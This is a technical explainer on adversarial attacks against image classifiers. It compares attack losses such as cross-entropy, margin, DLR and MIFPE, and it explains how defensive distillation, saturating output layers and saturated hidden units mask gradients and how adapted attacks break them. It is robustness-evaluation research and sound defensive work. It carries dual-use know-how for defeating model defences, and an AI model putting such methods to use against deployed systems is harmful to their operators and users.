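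A case with one pixel shows how this happens. Let t be the change in the pixel, limited to 0.15 in either direction. A's logit is 1.0 at t = 0 and falls by 3 per unit of t between t = −0.01 and t = 0.02, but is flat outside that range. B's logit is 0.9 at t = 0 and falls by 2 per unit throughout. At t = 0 the margin loss has a slope of 3 − 2 = 1, so the attack brightens the pixel. It gets stuck at t = 0.02, where A still leads B by 0.94 to 0.86. An attack that only raised B's logit would darken the pixel instead, and at t = −0.15 B wins by 1.20 to 1.03.

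Rescaling the logits doesn't help in this example because nothing rounds to zero, but random starts help because any start below −0.01 leads to the adversarial example. "Imbalanced Gradients" proposes Margin Decomposition attacks, which split the margin loss into its terms and attack them separately. Cross-entropy can have the same problem, since its gradient is also a sum of differences between logits.

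### How much the loss changes the measured accuracy

On Croce and Hein's 43 ℓ∞ models, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's advantage over the margin loss depended on the search method. With the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best, DLR averaged 50.47% and the margin loss 50.42%. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are milder. On individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy at most 5 percentage points lower than DLR did, but up to 21 points higher. On models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

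The averages include networks on which cross-entropy fails almost completely, so a gap of five points isn't typical. Yu and Xu list results for individual networks from 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The last column is the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits, large, CIFAR-10 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.87% |
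| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Robustness library, CIFAR-10 | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| MMA training, MNIST | 95.09% | 95.33% | 95.59% | 94.88% | 91.40% |

Excluding the Atzmon network, the median difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss on their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 is 1.7 points. Cross-entropy was stronger on three of those 18 networks.

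MIFPE gave the lowest accuracy of the four losses on every network tested. On CIFAR-10, it beat the margin loss by 0.01 points on the Atzmon network and by up to 2.24 points on the others. It came within 0.6 points of the RobustBench figure on each of these networks, with about a fiftieth of the steps. The Atzmon result suggests that avoiding softmax is enough when the scale of the logits is the main problem. The larger gains came on networks with ordinary logits, where rescaling mainly changes the weights of the wrong classes.

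T-MIFPE, the 2025 version in which Yu and colleagues recalculate the gap at every step, barely improved on these results. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, it helped most on one trained with a method called MMA, but that network still classified 47.05% of images correctly. AutoAttack reduced that figure to 39.76%, so none of the single losses overcame the main obstacle to attacking this network.

### Trying one wrong class at a time

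An untargeted attack that heads for the wrong class may never recover, as the example with the unreachable class C shows. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) proposes an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t on the loss

L_t = z_t − z_y

Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't t. On the image (0.6, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2), the run for C fails and the run for B succeeds.

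For a linear classifier, this method always finds an adversarial example if one exists within the ℓ∞ budget. Each L_t is a linear function of the pixels, so one sign step finds its maximum within that budget, and at least one of these maxima is positive if an adversarial example exists. This guarantee doesn't hold for a deep network, but the runs still explore directions that repeated untargeted runs may all miss. To keep the amount of computation comparable, MultiTargeted divides the usual number of random restarts among the classes.

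A black-box experiment supports the idea that cross-entropy attacks fail more often because they don't settle on one wrong class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that improve the loss. Against a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with untargeted cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. Fixing the leading wrong class as the target partway through raised the cross-entropy success rate to 98.0% but did not help the margin loss, which already uses the leading wrong class at every step. Square Attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the gap.

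Croce and Hein adapted DLR for the same purpose:

Targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator because, with the original one, targeting the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image would give a constant loss of −1. AutoAttack runs the targeted loss against nine classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only a small fraction of the 999 on ImageNet.

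The targeted attack is much slower, though. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that the targeted attack took 1,938 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 276 for a single untargeted run with DLR. It reduced robust accuracy from 68.23% to 67.29%.

### Changing the loss during the attack

Different losses fail on different images, so an attacker can also combine them in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Compared with using a single loss, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

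Al-Najjar and Jelasity make a smaller change to Auto-PGD. Their simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy only for the gradient computed before the main loop, and DLR for every later step. An extended version adds a few opening steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. The table shows the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 models trained on four datasets and attacked at 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

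| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Extended hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On all twelve networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, the simple hybrid improved on DLR by 0.18 to 1.10 points in about the same time. The extended hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on every network except the one for SVHN. They conclude that cross-entropy is better for starting an attack and DLR for continuing it. However, the reverse order also beat pure cross-entropy on all eight networks where they tried it, so some of the benefit may come simply from using two losses.

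Robey and colleagues had constructed a case in which an image has a high cross-entropy loss but is still classified correctly. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters in practice. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, PGD failed on 190 images for which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, even though PGD's versions of those images had a higher cross-entropy loss, by 0.105 on average. Across networks and comparison attacks, Liu and colleagues put the rate of such cases at 1.5% to 3%.

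The Sequential Difference Maximization attack works in stages. The first stage minimises the true class's probability. Each later stage maximises a ratio that increases as the leading wrong class overtakes the true class, while pushing down the class ranked second, then third, and so on. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage.

The gradient of the first stage's loss, −p_y, is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so a sign step changes the pixels in the same way under either loss. The later stages must therefore account for the improvement. Every stage also differentiates through softmax, so very large logits would stop this attack just as they stop one that uses cross-entropy.

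With 500 steps on ResNet-34 networks, Sequential Difference Maximization beat Auto-PGD's average ℓ∞ success rate by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.5 on Mini-ImageNet. Much of this gain may reflect the weakness of cross-entropy. Auto-PGD's scores were close to PGD's, which suggests that it too used cross-entropy, and the gain over Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 1.5 to 2.6 points. The gain also varied with the defence. On CIFAR-10, the gain over Auto-PGD was 1.5 points against standard adversarial training and 5.1 against a variant called MART. Over eight ResNet-34 networks, the new attack's success rate averaged 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the compute.

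### Combining losses across attacks

Other researchers keep the losses separate and take the best result for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds such ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of working within a fixed ε. The pool includes a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR, random restarts, and runs targeted at the nine most likely wrong classes. An algorithm divides a fixed number of forward and backward passes among these attacks, at each step making the addition that most improves the ensemble per pass, as measured on 17 training models.

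The algorithm kept both losses. Of the 12,000 passes per image in the ℓ∞ ensemble, 4,300 went to Auto-PGD with DLR and 3,200 to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Most of the passes were random restarts, and only 100 were targeted runs. For ℓ2, targeted runs got 4,700 passes. The value of targeting therefore depends on how perturbation size is measured and on which other attacks are in the ensemble.

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack at the standard budgets, on 13 models not used to build the ensembles. On average, their largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for ℓ2 and 0.6 points more for ℓ1, but by 0.2 points less for ℓ∞. The biggest ℓ2 gains came on ImageNet models, including one whose robust accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. AutoAttack averaged at most about 7,000 passes per image on any of these models, so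 the largest ensemble also had more computation available.

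## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Defensive distillation is a training method that greatly enlarges a network's logits as a side effect. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to make networks smoother, so that a small change to the image would change the output only a little. The method adapts distillation, which compresses a large network by training a smaller one to copy its probabilities.

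### Training at one temperature and testing at another

The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels. Throughout training, divide its logits by a temperature T, such as 100, before softmax.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
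3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, because the aim is no longer compression.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the student as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues justified the high temperature with the slope of each probability with respect to each pixel:

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i Σ_k p_k (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_k/∂x_j)

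If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. The designers expected the student's weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

But training adjusts the logits until z/T gives a low loss, so at T = 100 the network learns logits about 100 times as large. Their slopes grow by the same factor, which cancels the 1/T. In the worked classifier, the grey image would have logits of 200, 150 and 0 instead of 2, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 100, its probabilities would still be 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, and they would be exactly as sensitive to the pixels as before. At temperature 1, the cross-entropy gradient almost disappears.

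Carlini and Wagner confirmed on MNIST that defensive distillation makes the logits larger. The mean sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100, an 83-fold increase.

The soft labels seem to contribute little to the defense. Katzir and Elovici left out the teacher, trained one network at a high temperature and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attack matched those of the full method. Papernot and colleagues had credited the resistance to the information in the teacher's probabilities, because an attack still succeeded 86% of the time on a network trained with fixed labels of 0.9 for the true class. Katzir and Elovici's result suggests that the resistance came from the change in temperature.

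### The apparent success

The original tests used the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount to make the classifier predict a chosen class. Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset, targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and stopped each attack after it had changed 112 input values.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
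|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points and seemed to stop the fast gradient sign method. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that this attack's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% with a distillation temperature of T = 100.

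Some of the original measurements already suggested saturation, where softmax is too flat to give a useful slope. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. But at T = 20, the student's average confidence in its correct answers was about 99.6%, as one would expect if softmax were assigning nearly all the probability to the largest logit.

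"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" estimated the smallest perturbation that would change the label by counting the input values that the saliency attack changed. For MNIST, this average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08% with distillation. The attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image, so the second figure mostly shows that the attack ran until it reached its limit, not how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

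An attacker who knows the temperature can get around the defence by dividing the logits by it. Papernot and colleagues had also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it wasn't clear how an attacker could use knowledge of it.

### How attackers broke it

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked distilled networks with a modified saliency attack. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before softmax, then repeatedly changed the pixel that most increased the target class's probability. At T = 100, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On a network without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Distillation clearly did not make the network secure, but the comparison doesn't prove that it made the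 network weaker, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

Their later attacks avoided softmax by using the margin between logits. These attacks reached the chosen class for every image tested, on both datasets and under three measures of perturbation size. The table gives the average perturbation size needed to reach a random target class.

| Measure | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
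|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations had to be about 80% larger than without distillation. Even so, the ℓ∞ perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, which is less than six steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

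The saliency attack's success fell rapidly on MNIST networks as their training temperature rose from 1 to 100, as in the original tests. The average ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples found by the margin attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made adversarial examples harder for some attacks to find without moving them further away.

Other attacks never used the distilled network's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained a substitute network on the distilled network's outputs and attacked the substitute with the fast gradient sign method. The resulting images fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) broke the defence using only the predicted labels. Its attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies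 and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that the original method masked gradients. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the student to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, it correctly classified or detected a large share of one-step and saliency adversarial examples with an ℓ2 size below 4. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and an optimisation attack still got past the defence with some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary.

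### The one-step puzzle

Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, even after the logits were divided by T. They could not explain why, since the division undoes the scaling and should have made this attack work too.

The published evidence for this puzzle is thin. Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report, which is cited for it, describes a network deployed at temperature 1 and doesn't mention dividing the logits during the attack. At temperature 1, the attack's failure isn't puzzling. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) inspected one-step adversarial examples made on distilled networks and found that most of the MNIST images were identical to the originals because the gradient had vanished. This explains why the attack fails before the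 logits are divided, but not why it fails afterward.

If the attack does fail after the division, the student can't be just a standard network with larger logits. The saliency attack also hints at this, since a version that uses the slopes of the logits instead of those of the probabilities fails on distilled networks too. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version gives too much weight to classes with negligible probability and that larger logits make the problem worse. But multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every slope by 100, which leaves the attack's ranking of the pixels unchanged, so larger logits alone can't explain this failure either.

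Curvature might explain the one-step result, and that would be consistent with the success of attacks that take many steps. One-step perturbations could also fool distilled networks when the attacker calculated the direction on a substitute network. Running one-step and iterative attacks on the divided logits, with the same ε, would test the curvature explanation directly.

### Why simple targeted attacks work

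Ross and Doshi-Velez found that a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method also fooled distilled networks, even though it used cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. They observed that the untargeted gradients vanished while the targeted ones became very large.

Katzir and Elovici traced the difference to the logit gradient. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, the two gradients approach different limits:

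| Logit | Untargeted: p − y_true | Targeted: p − y_target |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 0 | +1 |
| Target class | 0 | −1 |
| Any other class | 0 | 0 |

A targeted attack moves against its gradient, which lowers the true class's logit and raises the target's. This is why a step targeted at B changed the label when the logits of the classifier in the worked example were multiplied by 1,000, while the untargeted step did nothing.

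Katzir and Elovici say that distillation typically increases the targeted gradient by several orders of magnitude. The logit gradient can't account for this, because its entry for B in the worked example is already −0.652 without distillation and can grow by only about half. Most of the increase in the input gradient comes from the Jacobian, whose entries grow with the logits. This increase doesn't affect a sign step, which uses only the sign of each entry in the input gradient.

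They tested the idea on networks trained to distinguish two randomly chosen MNIST digits. At T = 30, the untargeted one-step and iterative attacks failed on most images, while their targeted versions succeeded. This surprised the researchers, because with only two classes, avoiding one label means reaching the other. The formulas show how similar the two attacks are. If A is the true class, then the directions in which they move the image are

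Untargeted: p_B (∇_x z_B − ∇_x z_A)

Targeted at B: p_A (∇_x z_B − ∇_x z_A)

These directions are identical, and only the coefficients differ. At high confidence, p_A is close to 1 and p_B is close to 0. With exact arithmetic, the sign steps would be the same, so the different results come from rounding.

A targeted attack can still fail if its loss saturates. Distillation stopped the saliency attack, for example, even though that attack is targeted. Katzir and Elovici explain that it looks for one pixel to lower the true class's probability and another to raise the target's, and that the gradient for lowering the true class's probability vanishes. But the gradient for raising the target's probability vanishes too, because the attack as used against distillation differentiates the probabilities themselves. The slope of the target's probability p_t with respect to its logit is p_t(1 − p_t),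 which is close to zero when p_t is. Cross-entropy avoids this because differentiating its logarithm contributes a factor of 1/p_t, which cancels the p_t in the slope.

The way software computes the logarithm may also explain why the sources conflict. Carlini and Wagner report that a targeted L-BFGS attack on cross-entropy failed because its gradient rounded to zero. Software that rounds p_t to zero before taking the logarithm loses the −1 that Katzir and Elovici derive.

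### Does distillation stop untargeted attacks?

Katzir and Elovici say they prove that defensive distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks. In the abstract of the journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), they still say they prove it "highly effective" against these attacks. Their proof shows only that the logit gradient of one loss, cross-entropy for the true class, approaches zero as the temperature rises without limit, and an untargeted attacker can use other losses.

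The gradient of the untargeted margin loss doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Katzir and Elovici note that Carlini and Wagner's attack has no untargeted version, but replacing the chosen target with the highest-scoring wrong class creates one.

Alternatively, the attacker can target each wrong class in turn, as MultiTargeted does. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way to do this. When they tried every class on distilled networks and kept the easiest, they succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.7 on MNIST. Katzir and Elovici's own experiment is also a counterexample, since their classifier has two classes, which makes a targeted attack on it untargeted as well.

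The substitute attack did not need a target class either. Its designers suggested that distillation reduces gradients only near the training images. Katzir and Elovici argue that it removes them for every correctly classified image, including those outside the training set. Papernot and colleagues measured tiny gradients on nearly 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which fits the second account better, although some images kept a usable gradient. Neither account implies that distillation moves adversarial examples further from the original images.

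### Does blocking targeted attacks prevent learning?

Katzir and Elovici's second claim applies to more than distillation. They reason that the order of the classes in a network's output is arbitrary, so a network must be able to learn any assignment of labels to images. To learn in a reasonable time, it needs a large gradient whenever its answer disagrees with the label. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the wrong class were the correct label, just as training would if someone had swapped the labels. They conclude that a defence can block such attacks only by making the network unable to learn.

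The two calculations do share the logit gradient, but they use it differently. For a linear classifier with weights W_kj,

Training: ∂L/∂W_kj = (p_k − y_k) x_j

Attack: ∂L/∂x_j = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) W_kj

Suppose every weight in the worked classifier starts at zero. Each class then has a probability of 1/3, and the input gradient is zero for every target. But on the grey image, the gradient for the weights is −0.333 for each of A's weights and 0.167 for each of the others, so the classifier can start learning. A trained classifier must respond to the pixels somewhere, or it could not tell the classes apart, but it doesn't have to respond strongly close to each image.

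Another flaw in the argument is the assumption that a large gradient guarantees a successful attack. If the decision boundary is further from the image than the attacker's budget ε, there is no adversarial example within that budget, and the attack fails however clearly the gradient points towards the boundary.

Ross and Doshi-Velez provide a partial counterexample: they added the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss, which penalises sensitivity to the pixels. Their networks had much smaller targeted gradients than distilled ones and kept at least 97% of the usual accuracy on clean validation images. The networks resisted targeted one-step adversarial examples made on other networks, but attacks that used their own gradients still worked, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn without large input gradients.

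Networks trained for robustness are stronger evidence. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, one such network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, yet on about two-thirds of the images it withstood attacks targeted at each of the nine wrong classes.

A narrower version of Katzir and Elovici's argument is correct. With softmax and cross-entropy, when the model confidently predicts the true class, the gradient of the targeted loss with respect to the logits is always about +1 for the true class and −1 for the target. Changing the temperature can't remove this gradient, so to block it, a defender has to change the output function or the network that produces the logits.

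## Can a redesigned output layer block the gradient?

Defensive distillation left the gradient of a targeted attack intact. Tuna and colleagues tried to remove it as well by inserting a saturating function between the logits and softmax, which makes the gradients of both targeted and untargeted attacks nearly vanish. But the function keeps the logits in the same order, so it doesn't change the label, and an attacker can leave it out when computing the gradient.

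### A tanh between the logits and softmax

The added function is either the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

tanh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z))

The slope of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which equals 1 at z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. The network applies tanh to each logit separately and passes the results, written ẑ, to softmax. As in distillation, training divides the logits by a temperature T, but the division happens inside the tanh and the method needs no teacher network. Tuna and colleagues used T = 20 for MNIST and T = 50 for CIFAR-10, then set T to 1 after training.

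The chain rule gains one link. Softmax and cross-entropy still produce p_k − y_k, but this is now the slope with respect to ẑ_k, so the slope of tanh multiplies it:

∂L/∂z_k = (p_k − y_k)(1 − ẑ_k²)

∇_x L = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)(1 − ẑ_k²) ∇_x z_k

For the sigmoid, the extra factor is ẑ_k(1 − ẑ_k). Training pushes ẑ towards 1 for the true class and towards −1 for the others (or 0 with the sigmoid). The extra factor approaches zero at both extremes, so every term in the sum shrinks, whichever label the attacker uses in the loss.

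Softmax itself does not saturate in this design. With ten classes, the true class gets its highest possible probability when its ẑ is 1 and the other nine are −1:

e / (e + 9e⁻¹) = e² / (e² + 9) ≈ 0.451

The true class's entry in p − y is therefore at least 0.549 in size for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack on a fully saturated network, the entries are +0.451 for the true class and −0.939 for the target. With the sigmoid, the highest probability is only 0.232. The factor p − y stays large here, unlike in distillation, where it vanished, and the tanh alone masks the gradient.

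At a logit of 20, the exact slope of tanh is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Software stores tanh(20) as exactly 1 in both single and double precision, so it computes the slope as zero. In single precision, this happens for any logit beyond about ±9. Tuna and colleagues recommend high-precision arithmetic to avoid rounding errors, but double precision only moves the limit to about ±19.

Katzir and Elovici argued that a network cannot learn if it blocks targeted attacks. Tuna and colleagues get around this by using the high temperature only during training. With T = 20, a logit of 20 enters the tanh as 1, where the slope is 0.42, and dividing by T leaves 0.021, which is small but usable. At T = 1, the same logit is far into the flat region. The limit on the probability also means that even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.797, so training keeps making the logits larger in magnitude until the tanh is flat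 at T = 20 too.

### What the tests measured

The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. The first four attacks had a budget of 3/255, and the last two had an ℓ2 budget of 0.798. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | Normal | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
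|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | 72.38% | 13.88% | 4.07% | 1.64% |
| One step, targeted | 22.84% | 21.36% | 0.56% | 0.23% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
| Iterative, targeted | 57.36% | 57.22% | 0.46% | 0.22% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 2.93% | 1.36% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 2.22% | 0.87% |
| Clean accuracy | 83.95% | 84.68% | 82.37% | 80.15% |

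Taken at face value, these results are excellent. The tanh network would still classify about 79.4% of all test images correctly under the untargeted iterative attack, compared with 5.4% for the normal network, though its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

Other results suggest that the attacks barely searched the perturbations available to them. Doubling the budget to 6/255 raised the iterative attack's success rate on the tanh network only from 0.95% to 1.14%. On MNIST, doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate from 0.19% to 0.08%, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. On both data sets, the single-step attack also succeeded more often against the tanh network than the attack with 20 smaller steps.

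The sigmoid network was slightly easier to attack than the tanh network in every CIFAR-10 test, possibly because of rounding. At a logit of −20, the tanh rounds to exactly −1, so its computed slope is zero. The sigmoid's output at the same logit is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision stores accurately, so its computed slope isn't zero. Wrong classes usually have negative logits, so an attack on the sigmoid network can keep part of its gradient. But the MNIST results show no consistent difference between the two functions.

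The row for Carlini and Wagner's attack is the most informative. The attack succeeded on all images against distilled networks because it avoids softmax, but it almost always failed here. Tuna and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and the weights but uses the model "as it is". An attack that treats ẑ as the logits computes the margin between two tanh outputs, which is just as flat as the tanh.

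Tuna and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failure to the added nonlinearity at the output. Saturation alone is enough to explain it, because DeepFool estimates the distance to a boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. When saturation makes that gradient almost zero, the estimate becomes enormous, and if the gradient is exactly zero, the estimate is undefined.

### Taking the tanh out

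The tanh always rises with its input, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest ẑ and the highest probability. In exact arithmetic, the network therefore labels each image the same way whether the tanh has T = 1, has T = 50, or is removed. All three versions have the same adversarial examples at the same distances. An attacker can search for them on whichever version has the best gradient, then submit them to the original.

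In the worked classifier with four pixels, subtracting 1.75 from each logit and multiplying by 80 leaves all the labels unchanged. For the grey image, the logits of 2, 1.5 and 0 become 20, −20 and −140. A tanh turns these into 1, −1 and −1, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.787. The entries of p − y are (−0.213, 0.107, 0.107), but all three tanh slopes round to zero, so the gradient at the pixels is zero. A sign step therefore returns the grey image unchanged, although the boundary with B is still 0.1 away.

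The simplest attack differentiates the margin loss on the logits before the tanh. Its input gradient is 80 × (−2, 2, 0, −1), and a sign step with ε = 0.15 gives the image (0.35, 0.65, 0.5, 0.35). This image's logits before the tanh are −16, 4 and −140. The full classifier, including the tanh, now labels the image B with a probability of 0.787, the same probability it gave A for the original image.

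The attacker can also keep the tanh and restore the training temperature. With T = 20, the inputs to the tanh are 1, −1 and −7, and the input gradient is (−0.94, 0.53, −0.21, −0.47). Its signs match those of the original classifier's gradient. Training had to use gradients calculated at this temperature, so a defender can't make them useless without stopping the network from learning.

The second attack's sign step also darkens x_3, which gives logits of −28, −8 and −140. B has the highest logit, but the tanh outputs are −1, −0.9999998 and −1, so its lead at the output is tiny. If B's logit had been −10, single precision would have rounded all three outputs to −1, and the software would have had to break a tie. An attacker should therefore check each image on the full classifier and keep raising the rival's logit if necessary.

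Nobody appears to have published either attack on Tuna and colleagues' networks, so the networks' real robust accuracy is unknown. Mathematically, removing the tanh leaves the adversarial examples in place. But the number of images that have one within 3/255 has to be measured, because training through a tanh might also have changed the weights in a helpful way. Tuna and colleagues mention Square Attack, which needs no gradient, as a way to break defences that mask gradients, but they did not run it.

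### Where attackers have adapted

Attackers have measured the effect of similar changes on other defences. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks whose hidden units saturate. Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) studied GAIRAT, a variant of adversarial training, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The last two defences in the table come from that paper.

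| Defence | Robust accuracy, standard attack | Robust accuracy, adapted attack | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid network, MNIST | 96.6% | 1.7% | Reduced the steepness of the sigmoids |
| Saturated ReLU network, MNIST | 98.0% | 8.4% | Scaled down the logits |
| GAIRAT, CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 53.76% | 43.89% | Multiplied the logits by 10 |
| GAIRAT, CIFAR-10, 40 steps and five starts | 50.32% | 43.27% | Multiplied the logits by 10 |
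| Fixed class centres, CIFAR-10 | 24% | Under 0.5% | Minimised the distance to a wrong class's centre |
| Error-correcting codes, CIFAR-10 | 57% | Under 5% | Removed sigmoids and logarithms, and used the margin loss |

The CIFAR-10 attacks all had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Some reduced accuracy almost to zero, while others reduced it by seven to ten points, so a network can have both hidden gradients and real robustness.

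### Hidden units that saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli took their idea from biological neurons, whose branches respond to their inputs in a switch-like way. They reasoned that small changes to many pixels would not add up in a network of such switches, so they added a penalty to the training loss for every unit outside the flat part of its activation function. The penalty is the positive part of the input for a ReLU and the slope for a sigmoid. They gradually increased the weight of the penalty during training.

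On MNIST, under a one-step attack with ε = 0.25, Nayebi and Ganguli's sigmoid network kept an accuracy of 94.43%, compared with 0% without the penalty and 81.71% with adversarial training. A convolutional network kept 98.45%. They also reported resistance to targeted iterative attacks, which they attributed to the flatness of the function the networks had learned.

Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so the one-step attack returned the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

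To fix this, they lowered the sigmoids' gain (the constant that multiplies each sigmoid's input) while computing the gradient. A saturated unit's output barely changes when the gain falls a little, but its slope can become large enough for the computer to store. They then tested the resulting images on the network with its original gain. The attack worked well when the gain was below a thousandth of its original value. In the ReLU network, softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the final layer's outputs instead.

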